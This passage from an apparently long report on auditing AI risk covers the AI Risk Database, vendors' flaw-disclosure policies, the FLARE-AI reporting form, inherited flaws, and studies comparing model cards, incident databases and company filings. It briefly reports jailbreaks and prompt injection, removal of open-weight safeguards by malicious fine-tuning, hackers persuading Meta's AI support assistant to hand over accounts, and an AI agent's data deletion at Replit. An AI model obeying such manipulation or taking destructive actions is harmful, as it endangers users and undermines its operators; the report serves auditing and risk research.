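Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI testing software, tried to cover far more models by testing them automatically. Its AI Risk Database opened in March 2023 with test results and scores for more than 170,000 public models, according to the company's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023). Users could look up an exact version of a model, read other users' reports, and see whether the same file appeared in several models. The last feature is especially useful to auditors, because when they find a harmful file in one model, they may be able to find other models that contain it.

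The scores covered security, fairness and operational reliability, and ranked each model against the others the company had tested. A model could rank above most others and still fail often, since half of the image classifiers failed 38% of the tests that used simple changes, such as flipping a picture or raising its contrast. The company ran tests only if the developer had named a dataset that the company could find, so poorly documented models, which arguably needed outside tests the most, were the least likely to get them.

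That August, MITRE (2023) announced that it would help improve the database and planned to host it long term alongside ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at Indiana University were to add scans of the code behind the models.

The site was still online in August 2026 but showed few signs of activity. MITRE promises continuous updates on the home page, *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*. The top report concerns a jailbreak of Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model from 2023, and has five votes. The others concern small models, some for simple games and robotics exercises, and have one vote or none. The site still uses Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy*, dated April 2023.

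Old reports may have kept the most votes, so this doesn't prove that nobody maintains the database. An auditor should still treat the database as a historical source unless an entry has a recent date. A missing entry for a current model is not evidence about that model's risks.

### Where testers can send what they find

A catalogue of outside reports depends on people finding flaws and having somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched each vendor's website, the main platforms for reporting security flaws, and the wider web.

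Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. About 40% offered rewards for valid reports, and the rest had an unpaid programme or just a contact address. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. They suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

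A channel for reporting security flaws may not accept reports about a model's behaviour. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how often those policies included or excluded some common problems.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
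| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws or threaten their intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept those that users are most likely to notice. Google rejects jailbreaks because, according to its policy, they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Both are reasonable grounds for not paying a reward. But a jailbreak that produces a fraudulent video also affects the person who receives the video, and an auditor would still want to know about it.

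An auditor who asks a vendor for its record of reported flaws should therefore also ask for its policy on reporting them. If the policy excludes hallucinations, the absence of hallucinations from the record is not evidence that the product doesn't produce them. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and vendors had been revising them often, so some exclusions may have changed since.

### FLARE-AI and the details a report needs

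Reports also get lost because each organisation asks for different information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and databases, including the AI Incident Database and AVID. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms, and there was little evidence that the companies passed reports on to one another.

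Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a flaw report needs more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people can use it through Anthropic's website, an API or another company's product. To reproduce a flaw, a developer needs to know the version and how the user accessed the model. The user's location may also matter because laws differ. Most of the 12 systems compared asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

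Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to address these problems, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. People filling in the form first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, they get guidance on which authorities to contact instead, because possessing or sending the material can be a crime.

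Suppose a tester finds that a video service will animate a stranger's photograph without asking for consent. The flaw has not yet harmed anyone, but a fraudster could use it, so the tester answers questions about malicious use and skips those about past harm. Only six fields are required, but a tester can fill in up to 30. The tester can then download the report or send it to several recipients at once, such as the company that runs the service, the developer of the underlying model and a public database. The file is machine-readable, so recipients don't have to retype it.

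FLARE-AI would give model-level catalogues much better source material, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. FLARE-AI does not oblige recipients to act on a report or publish it. Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning or shared training data.

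### How flaws pass from one model to another

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a particular task. Most companies that adapt a model start with someone else's, so a flaw in the product can come from the original training data, the base model, the new data or the code.

The sentiment classifier's full name, distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english, identifies its base model and fine-tuning dataset. Its developers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a general language model, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The bias about countries could have come from either, and the AVID report does not establish which. DistilBERT may have learned from its training text to associate some countries with war, or the reviews may have mentioned those countries mainly when discussing sad films.

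An auditor could look for the source of the bias by running the same sentence through other classifiers. The base model is the more likely source if the bias also appears in DistilBERT models fine-tuned on different reviews, and the dataset is more likely if it appears in other base models fine-tuned on SST-2. The source determines which other products might have the flaw, and whether a company could fix its own product by changing the fine-tuning data.

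Flaws can also spread through code. Researchers at Indiana University found that people's own copies of public repositories often contained new vulnerabilities or kept old ones that the original developers had since fixed. A company may therefore be running code with a flaw that no longer exists in the version its auditor looks up.

Rao and colleagues found the same problem in their cards. Some developers had written that a limitation affects all fine-tuned versions of a model. The instructions to GPT-4o classed such statements as bad entries unless they specified which risk the later models would inherit. This rule also makes sense for auditors, because a general warning about inheritance doesn't identify what they should look for.

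### Why the auditor has to test the derivative

Knowing a parent model's flaws helps an auditor choose tests for its derivative, a model made by adapting it. The auditor can't predict the results from those flaws, because fine-tuning might remove a bias, make it worse or hide it in the cases that the developer happened to check. If the derivative's card copies its risk section from the parent's card, that section is evidence about the parent and doesn't show that anyone has tested the derivative.

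Good test results, like bad ones, may not carry over to modified versions of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people can disable an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. To account for this, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might, and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This is more informative than testing the original model alone, but it covers only the kinds of fine-tuning that OpenAI tried.

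A change of version can matter as much as fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 72 language models as controllers for robots that assist patients. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, but gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, an older proprietary model from OpenAI, had a rate of 93.3%. An auditor who recorded only that a robot used a proprietary model, or a model from OpenAI, would leave out the most important fact, which is the exact model version.

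Developers do not always make the version easy to find. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an earlier study that recommended adding categories for versions and attribution to documentation standards. Until developers document versions consistently, the auditor should record the date of the test along with the version and, for an open-weight model, a digital fingerprint of its files. If the company later replaces the model, readers of the audit can see that the results no longer apply.

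To retest an inherited flaw, an auditor can run the same inputs through the parent and the derivative under the same settings. For a product built on the sentiment classifier, the auditor would run the film sentence with each country's name. The auditor should then add sentences about songs, restaurants and people, in case the developer trained the model to handle only the famous example. If the parent shows the bias and the derivative does not, the auditor can report an improvement on these inputs, but not that the bias is gone.

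For an open-weight model, the auditor also has to decide which modifications by other people to consider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that worst-case assessments include malicious fine-tuning, but says that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The audit should therefore state which modifications the auditor tried and how much effort went into them.

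## Whether expected risks match recorded harms

Anyone who chooses tests from a list of risks relies on its writers to have identified the right risks. Rao and colleagues examined this by comparing the risks that developers and researchers had written about with the harms in the AI Incident Database. Other researchers have since done a similar comparison using the warnings that publicly traded companies give their investors.

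### Developers, researchers and incidents compared

Rao and colleagues sorted all three records into the seven MIT domains. For the risks developers report, they used 37,401 mentions in Hugging Face model cards, including copies. For the risks researchers describe, they used 967 entries from the MIT repository, and for recorded harm, the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. GPT-4o classified the mentions and incidents, while the repository entries kept the labels MIT's coders had given them.

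| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40% together with domain 7 | 27% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| 3. Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
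| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | about 40% together with domain 1 | 24% |

The 40% is the combined share of discrimination and toxicity and of system safety, calculated by subtracting the researchers' other five domains from the total. In MIT's later count of 1,725 risks, discrimination and toxicity made up 14% and system safety 26%, so the split among the earlier 967 risks was probably similar.

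These figures are shares of entries and don't measure rates of harm. About 191 of the 869 incidents involved malicious use and about 235 involved discrimination or toxicity. If the editors had found another 191 cases of malicious use, its share would have risen from 22% to 36%. The share for discrimination and toxicity would have fallen from 27% to 22%, even though the amount of that harm had not changed. Each incident also counts equally, whether it hurt one person or thousands.

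### How a confidence interval for the difference works

Some of the differences in the table could be due to chance, so Rao and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each one. The simplest formula for such an interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of entries used to calculate them. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary across new samples of the same size. If the sampling were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

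For malicious use, the incidents' share is 0.22 of 869 and the researchers' share is 0.17 of 967:

- The first term under the root is 0.22 × 0.78 / 869, or 0.000197.
- The second is 0.17 × 0.83 / 967, or 0.000146.
- The root of their sum is 0.0185, and 1.96 times that is 0.036.

The difference is therefore 5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.6. The interval doesn't include zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

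Rao and colleagues used a more careful method, the Miettinen–Nurminen score interval. For each possible value of the true difference, it calculates the standard error that value would imply, then keeps the values that the data do not contradict. The choice of method matters most for shares close to zero, such as the developers' 0.6% for human-computer interaction, where the simple formula is unreliable. For malicious use, the two methods give almost the same result.

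Neither method accounts for differences in labelling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use that MIT's coders had put elsewhere. If GPT-4o had labelled the repository as it did the incidents, the researchers' share could have been up to 3.3 points higher, though the increase would be smaller if GPT-4o had also moved some entries out of the domain. An increase of 3.3 points would shrink the gap between researchers and incidents to 1.7 points, with an interval from about −2 to 5.4. The gap might therefore come from the labelling.

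### What copied model cards do to the figures

The formula also assumes that the entries are independent, which copied model cards are not. If a hundred developers copy a paragraph about bias, the count goes up by a hundred, even though only the developer who wrote the paragraph assessed the risk.

Copying makes the developers' figures look more precise than they are. If all 37,401 mentions were independent, the margin of error around the developers' 4% for malicious use would be 0.2 percentage points. With the catalogue's 2,863 distinct entries, it would be 0.7 points. Both margins are much smaller than the 18-point gap between the developers' figure and the incident figure, so copying does not explain it.

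However, copying may affect the shares themselves. Rao and colleagues kept the copies because the same risk can also appear in several research papers, and the same harm in several news reports. This argument works for the repository but not for the incident database, where they counted the 869 incidents rather than the 4,406 reports about them. Each copy of a developer's warning therefore adds to the count, but additional news reports about an incident do not.

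Rao and colleagues also give the same shares for discrimination (44%) and system safety (37%) with and without the copies. Both sets of figures could be right, but that would be something of a coincidence.

### The three conclusions

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers write about bias and technical failure more than the incidents would suggest, but that the developers' concerns are still relevant because these two domains account for 51% of the incidents. The incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll.

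The 51% depends heavily on the choice of database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and the OECD's Monitor and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents. Only 13% of these concern system safety, while 43% concern malicious use. Bias and system safety together are very unlikely to reach half, because bias would have to account for about 37 of the remaining 44 percentage points. Developers' concerns may still be valid, but the 51% is weak evidence that they are.

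The second conclusion is that socioeconomic harm, overreliance on AI, and privacy and security are more prominent in research than in the incident record. Rao and colleagues see this as foresight, since harm to society often takes years to appear and is hard to trace. This is plausible, but the figures would look the same if researchers were exaggerating these risks, and the incident database can't show which explanation is right because it misses most slow harms.

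They write that these three domains appear nearly three times as often in research as in incidents, and over ten times as often as in developers' risks. The first ratio is about right (37% against 14%), but the developers' total is about 5%, so the second should be about seven.

The excess in privacy and security comes entirely from security. Leaks of private information make up 6% of the researchers' risks and 7% of the incidents. Security vulnerabilities and attacks make up another 6% of the researchers' risks but only 1% of the incidents, possibly because testers often find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

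Third, Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that developers overlook malicious use is strong. The gap is 18 points in the AI Incident Database and would be about 39 in the larger collection. They suggest that such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which is especially hard for developers to anticipate.

The five-point gap for researchers is fragile, but the gap may be larger for some kinds of misuse. Fraud and manipulation make up 15% of the incidents and disinformation and surveillance 7%, which leaves almost none of the malicious-use share for cyberattacks and weapons. In MIT's later count, cyberattacks and weapons account for 5 of the 16 percentage points for malicious use. Researchers therefore devote only about 11% of their entries to the kinds of misuse that make up 22% of the incidents.

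The claim that misinformation is overlooked fits researchers (6% against 13%) better than developers (10% against 13%). In Rao and colleagues' figures, bias and technical failure together account for 51% of incidents, and malicious use and misinformation for 35%, although they write in their introduction that malicious use and misinformation account for the largest share.

### Whether the records complement each other

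Rao and colleagues infer from these differences that the records complement each other, and some of their figures support this. Auditors of the video service who read only model cards would find little about fraud, which incident reports would cover. Incident reports alone would tell them little about overreliance, which accounts for about 17 of the 869 incidents but about 68 entries in the repository. A CSET report on how AI leads to harm also warns against relying on model-based approaches alone, because they could miss failures of human oversight and harms that arise when an organisation integrates a system into its work.

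Only about 35 of the 869 incidents are in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which weakens Rao and colleagues' claim that the repository and the incident database both supply examples of broad harm to society. For most such harms, an auditor would have to rely on the repository, which seldom includes a documented case.

Evidence that the records differ does not show that auditors do better with all three. The records might differ partly because one is biased, and a biased record could lead auditors to spend time on the wrong tests. To find out, researchers could ask several groups of auditors to examine the same system, give some groups one record and others all three, and count the real flaws each group finds in a fixed time. Rao and colleagues did not run such a trial. That the records complement each other is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has tested it in an audit.

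Rao and colleagues concede that the line between developers and researchers is blurred, because many people are both. Their catalogue omits what developers write on GitHub or in internal company records. They add that all three records leave out users, affected communities, civil society groups, lawyers and specialists in fields such as health care.

They also found no standard way of describing a risk. They recommend that every entry at least state the situation in which the harm might occur, because a vaguely described risk can match many different harms.

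### Company filings as a second test

Model cards are voluntary, so their gaps may reflect a lack of effort. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in regular filings. They may face legal liability for misleading statements, so they have a stronger reason than most developers on Hugging Face to describe these risks carefully. This incentive covers only risks that might cost investors money.

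Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had named the risks behind their own incidents. They collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to assign each incident and each passage about an AI risk to one of the 24 MIT subdomains. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages (kappa of 0.92 and 0.89).

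For 1,901 of the incidents, a company had made filings both before and after. The company named the type of risk both before and after the incident in 845 cases (44%), only afterwards in 99 (5%), only beforehand in seven, and at neither time in 950 (50%).

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The filings that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made before and after the incident both included that type of risk. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but neither filing mentioned a matching risk.

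Across the sample, companies named the type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, which include false chatbot answers, unreliable performance and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the centralisation of power.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. For example, a person injured by a faulty car can sue, but no individual has an obvious legal claim when the press is weakened. This explanation fits the figures, but the researchers had no data on what each incident cost the company.

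### How much of the match is luck

A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To measure this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The table shows how often a company had named the risk before the incident.

| | Actual data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
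| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

Companies warn of social system harms too rarely for chance to explain. But a broad list of risks would account for most of their apparent foresight about system failures.

Companies have been naming more risks. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to be learning from their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company naming a type of AI risk for the first time, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous 12 months. Nearly all of these first mentions came after the release of ChatGPT, so companies were probably responding to general attention to AI.

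Companies also usually add nothing about a risk to their warnings after the harm occurs. They had named the risk both before and after 845 incidents. In 378 of these cases the passage did not change, and in 368 it changed without adding anything about that risk. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's January filing had listed security weaknesses in its AI, and Allmendinger and colleagues classed the later revision as unspecific.

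The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. It also contains few incidents of malicious use, which makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample. In many malicious-use cases, the databases do not identify a company that provided or deployed the system. The study therefore provides the least evidence on malicious use, which model cards also cover poorly. In 42% of the fraud incidents it could test, companies never named the risk.

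### Looking for the event itself

A passage in a company filing can describe the same type of risk as an incident without disclosing that anything happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, therefore searched filings for the incidents themselves. They linked 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and checked each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

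They could identify the event in only four cases, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.3%). In three more, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, they found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they found nothing related.

Money and legal proceedings seem to explain most of the exceptions. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. By contrast, 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to no specific disclosure.

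The search was fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents without specific disclosure and found nothing the search had missed, although the true miss rate could be as high as 7%. The category for lawsuits and investigations is much less reliable, because a second coder disagreed with all three of its labels. Chincholikar and Chawla then reviewed those cases and moved one into the group with an identifiable event, which would raise the total from four to five.

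They also caution that an incident's absence from the filings doesn't prove wrongdoing. The incident may have been too small to matter to investors, or the company may have disclosed it elsewhere, such as in a press release.

### Why the answer depends on what counts as a match

One study finds a match for half of the incidents and the other for about one in 75. The samples differ, but most of the gap comes from different definitions of a match.

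| What the company's filings must contain | Incidents compared | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| At least the same class of technology or of harm | 307 | 93% |
| Any harm from AI | 1,901 | 74% |
| A risk in the same MIT domain | 1,901 | 58% |
| A risk in the same MIT subdomain | 1,901 | 50% |
| At least the same class of technology and of harm | 307 | 30% |
| A report of the incident by the company itself | 1,901 | 1.7% |
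| Enough detail to identify the event | 307 | 1.3% |

Broad categories make companies' warnings seem to match recorded harms more closely than they do. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched the same filings to harms by domain instead of subdomain, the share of social system harms that companies had never named fell from 98% to 58%. A warning about false chatbot answers now also counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem, which is in the same domain. Rao and colleagues' table uses the same seven domains, so it probably hides mismatches here too, as it does for fraud and cyberattacks.

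Even when a passage and an incident match by subdomain, the passage can describe the harm only in general terms. In a check of 94 incidents with a matching passage, two language models each judged that the passage described the kind of harm that had occurred for 89 of the incidents. But one of the models classed 43 of those passages as general. An example is Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which matched an incident where its Bing chatbot invented information during long conversations.

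The right definition of a match depends on what an auditor wants to know. A match by risk type can show that management had considered a kind of harm, and the auditor can then ask what the company did about it. Only a match by event can show that the company has told investors about a failure. Such matches are rare, so an auditor should never treat a filing that mentions no failures as evidence that none occurred.

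### What UK annual reports add

The US studies cover only companies with a recorded incident. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) studied UK listed companies in general. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

Far fewer reports, only 4.3% of those from 2025, had substantive disclosure of AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it explained how the risk arises and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Most other reports that mentioned AI risk only named an area, such as compliance with AI regulation, without describing how the company might fail or what it was doing about the risk.

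Companies hardly ever reported actual harm. The model found possible cases in seven of the 9,821 reports, but when Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, only four reports described a real incident. They had no separate list of incidents to compare with the reports, so they can't say how many the companies left out. They think the small number almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents happen.

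The classification is good enough to show the overall trend but less reliable for detail. One person checked the labels, using reports from large companies only, and agreement on the ten categories of AI risk was low. The distinction between moderate and substantive disclosure also depends partly on judgement.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, an earlier US study by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), analysed over 30,000 annual filings from more than 7,000 companies. Jaworski and Sutton report that it also found a steep rise in mentions of AI risk but little specific detail on how companies were reducing that risk.

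### Where filings and model cards agree

Legal liability does not seem to fix the main weakness of model cards. Only about 2% of the cards in Rao and colleagues' snapshot had real content on risks, and only 4.3% of the UK reports had substantive disclosure. The two figures come from different tests, so the second doesn't show that companies do better. In both cases, an auditor who checked only whether a document mentions risks would greatly overestimate how much information about them it contains.

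Both kinds of document also cover technical failure better than harm to society. The two studies are not fully independent, because Daniele Quercia co-wrote both the catalogue paper and *Whose Risks Count?*, and both use language models to apply the MIT categories. But the shuffled data make it unlikely that the gap in the filings results only from how many risks each company lists.

Discrimination is the largest subject in the model cards, but companies never named it in their filings for more than half of the discrimination incidents in the sample. Developers hardly mention the economic and cultural devaluation of human work in model cards, while companies named it in their filings for most of the matching incidents. An auditor of a listed company can therefore learn from reading its filings alongside the model card, especially about harms that could lead to lawsuits or lost revenue. Neither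 document is likely to help with disinformation or the centralisation of power, and the MIT repository is a better place to start on those subjects.

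## Linking the records through shared identifiers and similarity search

An auditor who consults a model card, a list of risks and an incident database has to work out which entries belong together. Software can match entries exactly if the records share categories or identifiers. Otherwise, it can search for entries with descriptions similar to that of the product under audit. Exact matches are easier to check but require someone to have filled in the right fields, while similarity search works on almost any text but only suggests possible matches.

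### Common categories in the MIT AI Risk Navigator

The simplest way to link records is by shared category. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that sorts four MIT datasets, on risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations, by the MIT risk domains. An auditor who opens the page for fraud can see the published risks, the recorded incidents and the relevant laws in one place.

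Michaels and colleagues describe this as "co-location rather than synthesis", because readers have to draw the connections themselves. They also warn that the governance documents come disproportionately from the United States, and that each incident is labelled with only one risk domain, even if it spans several.

*RiskNet* (2026) presents a dataset of incidents from news stories that avoids the second problem by allowing several domains per incident. But it has 25 subdomains to MIT's 24, and its causal labels lack the "other" option that MIT's coders used for about a fifth of their entries. So even two datasets based on the same taxonomy may need a conversion table before anyone can join them.

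### Identifiers that stay the same

An identifier refers to a single event, unlike a category, which groups similar events. The Replit deletion is Incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database and AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry. Software that merged the two collections without matching these identifiers would count the deletion twice.

Kumar and colleagues never reassign a number in their registry. They also keep each record separate from its classifications, so a curator can reclassify an event without breaking links to it. Security researchers have long kept a similar separation, with one public list of individual software vulnerabilities (CVE) and another of types of weakness (CWE).

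*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a similar system for reports to authorities. The authority would give the first report a number, and the reporter would cite that number in any follow-up and in the final report. Reporters would also mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

FLARE-AI, the flaw-reporting form, produces files in JSON-LD, a format that lets programs follow links between records. If a report names a model, the software adds the model's developer to the list of recipients. But Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI without a central copy of reports, so each recipient would probably give the same report its own number, and somebody would still have to link those numbers.

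### Describing a system and its risks with AIRO

Shared categories and identifiers show that two records are related, but not how. An ontology, which is a machine-readable vocabulary of things and the relations between them, can express the relation. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two ontologies that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 kinds of thing, such as "AI system" and "risk", and 61 relations, such as "has risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 terms that are more specific, including 118 purposes for which people use AI and 44 sources of risk.

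Each fact is a short statement with a subject, a relation and an object. Golpayegani and colleagues use the example of Proctify, a fictional exam-monitoring tool. Separate statements give its version, its model, a dataset and the risk that it may be inaccurate for students with darker skin. If many developers described their systems this way, an auditor could search for every education product with that risk and no bias test.

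They also described two real cases from AIAAIC. Spanish police use the first system, VioGén, to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence is likely to be attacked again. The second, Uber's Real Time ID, checks drivers' faces. Drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contracts and licences, and the reported errors particularly affected ethnic minorities. The table applies AIRO's main concepts to the Uber case.

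| AIRO concept | Meaning | Uber example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The system in use | Real Time ID |
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | Lower accuracy for some ethnic groups |
| Risk | A state of uncertainty that could lead to harm | The system may not recognise a genuine driver |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | The driver fails two checks in a row |
| Impact | The effect on people, society or the environment | The driver unfairly loses work |
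| AI subject | The people whom the system affects | Drivers, especially from ethnic minorities |
| Risk control | A measure against any part of this chain | A person reviews failed checks |

AIRO separates consequence from impact because the international standards it draws on define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and rights. A user can also attach a risk to one component instead of the whole system. In the Uber case, an auditor could attach the inaccuracy to the face-recognition model and the rule about two failures to the surrounding service.

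AIRO and VAIR are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. The group started in 2019 with terms for how organisations handle personal data. It has since used concepts from AIRO and VAIR to create extensions for AI and the EU AI Act, and to expand its existing extensions for technology and risk. A company that turns customers' photographs into videos could therefore describe its use of personal data and its AI risks in one vocabulary.

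Few people have used the vocabulary for this so far. Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of 63 works citing AIRO reused it in some form, but only two did so through the Data Privacy Vocabulary. IBM uses AIRO. Its paper *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes software that links risks in different taxonomies to each other, and then to tools that detect them or actions that reduce them.

Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ontologies on few examples and that their reading of the EU AI Act may limit the ontologies' use. They also annotated the three examples by hand, which would take a long time for thousands of incidents. The MIT repository is a spreadsheet, so somebody would have to convert its entries too.

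### Proposals for a standard incident schema

An ontology is of little use if nobody collects the facts it describes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as of September 2024 and proposed a standard set of 30. Four of the 30 contain details from the person submitting the report. Of the other 26, the two databases had only five in common: the incident's number, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Neither had a field for the application's version or the incident's severity or cause.

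The proposed schema includes all three, but it has no field for the base model or the training data. An auditor could learn from it which release of a chatbot failed, but not which base model to look up in a model-level catalogue.

A standard schema also wouldn't settle which events belong in a database, so two databases could use the same 30 fields and still record different events. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC's entry on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre because no AI application caused the smog, but AIAAIC's broader scope allows such entries.

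### A constructed example of a linked record

The record below concerns a video service like the one in the earlier examples. The MIT category and the Toronto incident are real, but the service, its model, its data and the test are invented.

| Field | Entry | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | MIT subdomain "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" | Auditor's judgement |
| Incident | AI Incident Database, Incident 876 | Similar misuse; model in the incident unknown |
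| Deployed system | PortraitSpeak, release 3.2 | Auditor's observation |
| Base model | ExampleVideo | Company's statement |
| Model version | Revision of 4 May 2026, with a digital fingerprint | Auditor's check of the files |
| Dataset | ExampleFaces-2, used for fine-tuning; original training data unknown | Company's data sheet |
| Test | 12 November 2026: 200 requests to animate a stranger's photograph without proof of consent; 3 succeeded | Auditor's test log |

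The last column prevents a reader or a program from making the serious mistake of concluding that ExampleVideo produced the Toronto videos. It shows that the incident was the auditor's reason for running the test, and that the test is the only evidence about how PortraitSpeak behaves.

Such a record is most useful when new information appears. If somebody later discovers that ExampleFaces-2 contains photographs of people who never agreed to their use, the auditor can search for every system linked to that dataset. If a new incident report names ExampleVideo, the auditor knows which clients to warn.

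### Where the links break

Incident reports often don't name the model involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, while developers and deployers can collect much more about their own systems. An auditor who kept only incidents with a named model would exclude the Toronto fraud. The remaining incidents would probably over-represent ChatGPT and other famous products, because journalists know their names.

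Links can also become outdated. If PortraitSpeak's owner replaces the base model in January, the November test still describes the old one. AIRO has a relation for planned changes, and Proctify's description uses it to record a change of model, but companies also make unplanned changes. Giving every link a start and end date is safer than overwriting it.

Categories can change or be numbered inconsistently. MIT's subdomains, for example, have different numbers in its paper and on its website. A program that matched records by number alone could link a romance scam to a risk about bioweapons.

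Linking records by shared category also produces far too many links, because a risk fits many incidents and an incident can illustrate several risks. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 security categories to 451 records, an average of more than two each. In January 2025, about 130 incidents in the AI Incident Database concerned fraud or manipulation. If the MIT repository had 50 entries on the subject, matching them by category would produce about 6,500 pairs. Most would be useless to an auditor, who needs the few incidents that resemble the product being audited.

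### How RiskRAG drafts a risk report

Software can look for those few incidents by comparing descriptions. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, present a tool that drafts a risk report for an AI model. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes a text based on them. RiskRAG works as follows:

1. Software turns the model's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for 2,672 model cards and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and selects the most similar ones.
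2. GPT-4o extracts risks from these documents, rewrites them in a standard format, and adapts or drops those that don't fit the model.
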